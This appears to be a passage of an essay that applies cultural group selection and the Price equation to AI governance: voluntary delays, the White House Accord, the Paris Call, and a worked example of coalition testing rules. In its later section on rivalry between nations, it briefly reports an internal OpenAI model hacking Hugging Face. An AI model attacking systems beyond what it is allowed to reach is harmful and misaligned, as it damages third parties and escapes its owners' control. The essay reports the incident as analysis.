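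Survey answers probably understate how much nations can differ in their AI policy. Citizens of one country disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but its law applies to all of them. If everyone obeys the law, compliance does not vary within the country and $F$ is 1. Richerson and colleagues argue more generally that institutions preserve differences between groups while reducing differences among their members.

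However, a higher $F$ can also hinder a trait that benefits the group. Beheim and Bell (2024) show this in *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* for traits whose payoff depends on how many others have them, such as driving on the left. A common format for reporting AI accidents may be such a trait, since it is worth little to the first company that adopts it and a lot once most companies use it.

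### Few nations, and many that copy

Richerson and colleagues defend cultural group selection but concede that competition between countries is "seldom the key level" of selection. There are only about 200 countries, and the United States and China lead in AI. With only two nations to compare, as with firms A and B, we can't tell from growth which of their differences mattered. If the United States outgrew China over the next decade, the Price equation would give a positive selection term for any trait that only the United States has, including its AI policy, its constitution and its use of the Latin alphabet.

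States also disappear much less often than clans. If states that lacked some useful trait disappeared at a rate of 1% per generation, the trait would take nearly 15,000 years to spread from 5% of states to 95%. But nations can gain or lose ground without disappearing. If two equally large economies grow by 4% and 2% a year, one is twice the size of the other after 36 years. Inheritance is the weaker part of the case for selection among nations, because a government can reverse its AI policy after a single election, long before growth has changed the nation's relative size much.

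Nations also copy each other. Richerson and colleagues give the example of synthetic dyes, an industry British firms founded in the nineteenth century. German firms persuaded provincial governments to pay for research chemists at universities, then hired the chemists' students for the first industrial research laboratories. By 1900 German firms dominated the world market. After the Second World War, Britain and the United States copied German research institutions on a large scale. The German system spread first because the firms that used it grew, and later because other countries adopted it. This adoption by other countries is transmission if nations are the units.

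Copying is much faster than replacement, so a successful AI policy is more likely to spread by copying. But outsiders seldom see how all the rules of a foreign institution work together, and they can't easily try the rules out, because the rules work only once many people follow them. A government could copy the text of another country's testing law in a week and still lack the inspectors who make it effective.

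Handley and Mathew doubt how far evidence from modern states and firms applies to early societies, since governments impose rules from above in a way that herders do not. Evidence from small societies may likewise not apply to modern states. Evidence from New Guinea and Kenya shows that competition between groups can be intense and that cultures differ enough for it to matter, but not that such competition favours restraint among states with AI.

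### Restraint in late 2026

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for the ability to slow AI development if necessary. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), argued that this would take cooperation between companies and ultimately between governments, and that they had to prepare for it. By December one company had announced a delay, and two larger groups had made agreements. The sources on these events don't use the Price equation, so this section infers how it applies from what each group promised.

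In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had unilaterally delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

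In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, modelled the training delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. On these figures, Anthropic gives up two to three weeks for each day the world gains. The ratio is probably so poor because rivals keep working. Anthropic bears nearly all of the burden, while its competitors get the same extra days of preparation as everyone else and can also catch up or pull ahead.

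Selection acts against such a delay only if the company makes a habit of it. Suppose that AI companies' revenue doubles every year and that a six-week delay sets one company's growth back by six weeks. After a single delay, its revenue stays about 8% below what it would have been. If it delays by six weeks every year, its revenue is a third lower after five years than it would have been. A delay costs less if better security prevents a theft or wins customers, since Anthropic keeps those benefits.

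Some of Anthropic's reasons for waiting would disappear if AI were obedient, because nobody would need time to make a model follow its owner's intentions. But someone could still steal an obedient model, and customers could still order it to do harm.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more companies. In *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter describes it as voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Reuters reported these dates in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

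Each of the six members pays for its own staff and auditors, so taking part gives none of them much advantage over another, though an audit costs a small developer a larger share of its revenue than it costs Google. Developers outside the Accord, including those in China, avoid the expense. They still benefit when the audits prevent an accident that would have harmed people everywhere or led governments to restrict the whole industry.

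Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026), the signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

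Because each signer decides when testing is appropriate, the burden falls mainly on those that interpret the promise strictly. A lax signer gets the same good publicity with less testing. Issuing an alert causes a company some embarrassment but helps everyone who reads it. If only signers receive the alerts, that benefit stays inside the group and gives others a reason to join. If the alerts are public, Google and Meta can learn from their rivals' accidents without reporting their own.

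OpenAI and Anthropic belong to both coalitions, Google and Meta only to the Accord, and Microsoft only to the Paris Call, so OpenAI's growth would count as a success for either coalition, even though neither may have contributed to it. Companies also chose whether to join, and those that already test their models carefully give up least by signing. A coalition whose members grow fast may therefore have attracted fast-growing companies rather than helped them grow. Both agreements are too new to show whether their members will stay.

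### What a common rule changes

A common rule can protect costly restraint inside a coalition, because the within-group term of the Price equation depends on variation among the members. If all members spend the same on safety, none can outgrow the others by spending less. But the rule doesn't stop outsiders from spending less and outgrowing the members.

An example with ten equally large AI developers, six of them in a coalition, shows the size of both effects. The trait is the share of computing power that a developer uses for safety tests. A developer that uses none grows by a factor of 1.5, and each percentage point used for tests lowers this factor by 0.01. Without a common rule, three members of the coalition use 10% and the other seven developers use none. The table compares this case with two possible rules.

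| | No common rule | Each member spends 5% | Each member spends 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average testing at the start | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| Selection within the coalition | −0.0015 | 0 | 0 |
| Selection between coalition and outsiders | −0.0006 | −0.0006 | −0.0024 |
| Both selection terms | −0.0021 | −0.0006 | −0.0024 |
| Average testing at the end | 2.86% | 2.96% | 5.83% |

The 5% rule leaves total testing unchanged and removes more than two-thirds of the selection against testing. The 10% rule immediately doubles testing, through the transmission term, but also widens the gap with outsiders so much that total selection against testing is stronger than with no rule. If nothing else changes, the coalition's share of the industry falls from 60% to 43% over ten periods.

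The outcome changes if testing brings the coalition a benefit that outsiders don't share. Suppose customers trust a coalition that tests its models, and each percentage point of average testing among its members adds 0.015 to every member's growth factor. The coalition now outgrows the outsiders with or without a rule. Without a rule, the between-group term is +0.0003 and the term within the coalition is −0.0015, so testing still declines. Under the 10% rule, the terms are +0.0012 and zero, so testing spreads. The common rule raises $F$ from 0.29 to 1, so the benefit of 0.015 outweighs the cost of 0.01.

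All this assumes that members keep the rule. The Turkana, one of the four Kenyan peoples, have no central government, but Handley and Mathew report that warriors who show cowardice on a raid face beatings and fines from their age mates. Beheim and Bell note that punishment and reciprocity can align an individual's interests with the group's. Auditors could help by showing which companies fall short, but a voluntary agreement also needs some penalty for those that do. Even a well-enforced rule applies only to the conduct it covers, so companies that spend the same on audits can still compete by releasing models earlier or by giving less attention to risks that the auditors don't check.

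### Whether rivalry between nations rewards restraint

There is some hope that nations and coalitions that govern AI well will outgrow the rest, because good government has been an advantage before. Richerson and colleagues cite Dan Reiter and Allan Stam's finding that democracies have been more likely to win wars. Democratic leaders seem to choose wars more carefully, and they answer to voters when they lose. This may partly explain why democracies have been replacing autocracies for 200 years. Checks on a leader slow decisions but can prevent disastrous ones, and the same might be true of checks on AI.

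An incident in 2026 offers some support for the idea that carelessness can set a developer back. After an internal OpenAI model hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A more careful rival could have gained on OpenAI during the pause. But this argument is weaker if AI is assumed to be obedient, because a model would then never act against its owner's wishes. Owners who rush would have less to fear from their own AI, although they could still suffer from theft, misuse or badly chosen instructions.

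On a pessimistic reading, any coalition that slows down loses ground to its rivals. Axios reports that Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, warned that the fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. A coalition that delays loses time immediately, whereas the benefits of good government may take decades to show up in growth. In New Guinea, a useful trait took centuries to spread. If a lead of a few months in AI gave one nation a lasting military advantage, the contest would be over before slower forms of selection had much effect.

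Groups also didn't always succeed in past rivalries by showing restraint. In Kenya, differences in norms about raiding predicted cooperation between groups better than differences in any other kind of norm, and Handley and Mathew infer that selection between groups acted most strongly on norms of warfare. Competition between nations could similarly favour those whose companies cooperate best on weapons, and such nations might show little restraint even if they govern AI closely.

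The right reading probably depends on where the harm from careless AI falls. If a country's badly tested AI shuts down its own power grid, the country grows more slowly, so care is an advantage. If its AI helps someone make a virus that spreads around the world, every country suffers. When all lose the same fraction of their resources, relative growth doesn't change, and the careless country keeps whatever lead it gained by skipping the tests. Competition among nations can therefore favor those that prevent disasters at home without favoring those that prevent global ones.

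If every nation able to build advanced AI joined an agreement to restrain its development, no outsiders could gain from the members' restraint. The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040. According to Axios' *First look: New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), the proposal would do this through slower research, more openness from AI companies, and a wider spread of power across companies and countries. Openness would make it easier to see who was keeping to the agreement. Spreading power would make it harder for one winner to impose its aims on everyone, but it would also add members whose consent the agreement needs. Without outsiders, no rival group could replace the members if they governed badly, so the agreement would depend entirely on what its members were willing to enforce.
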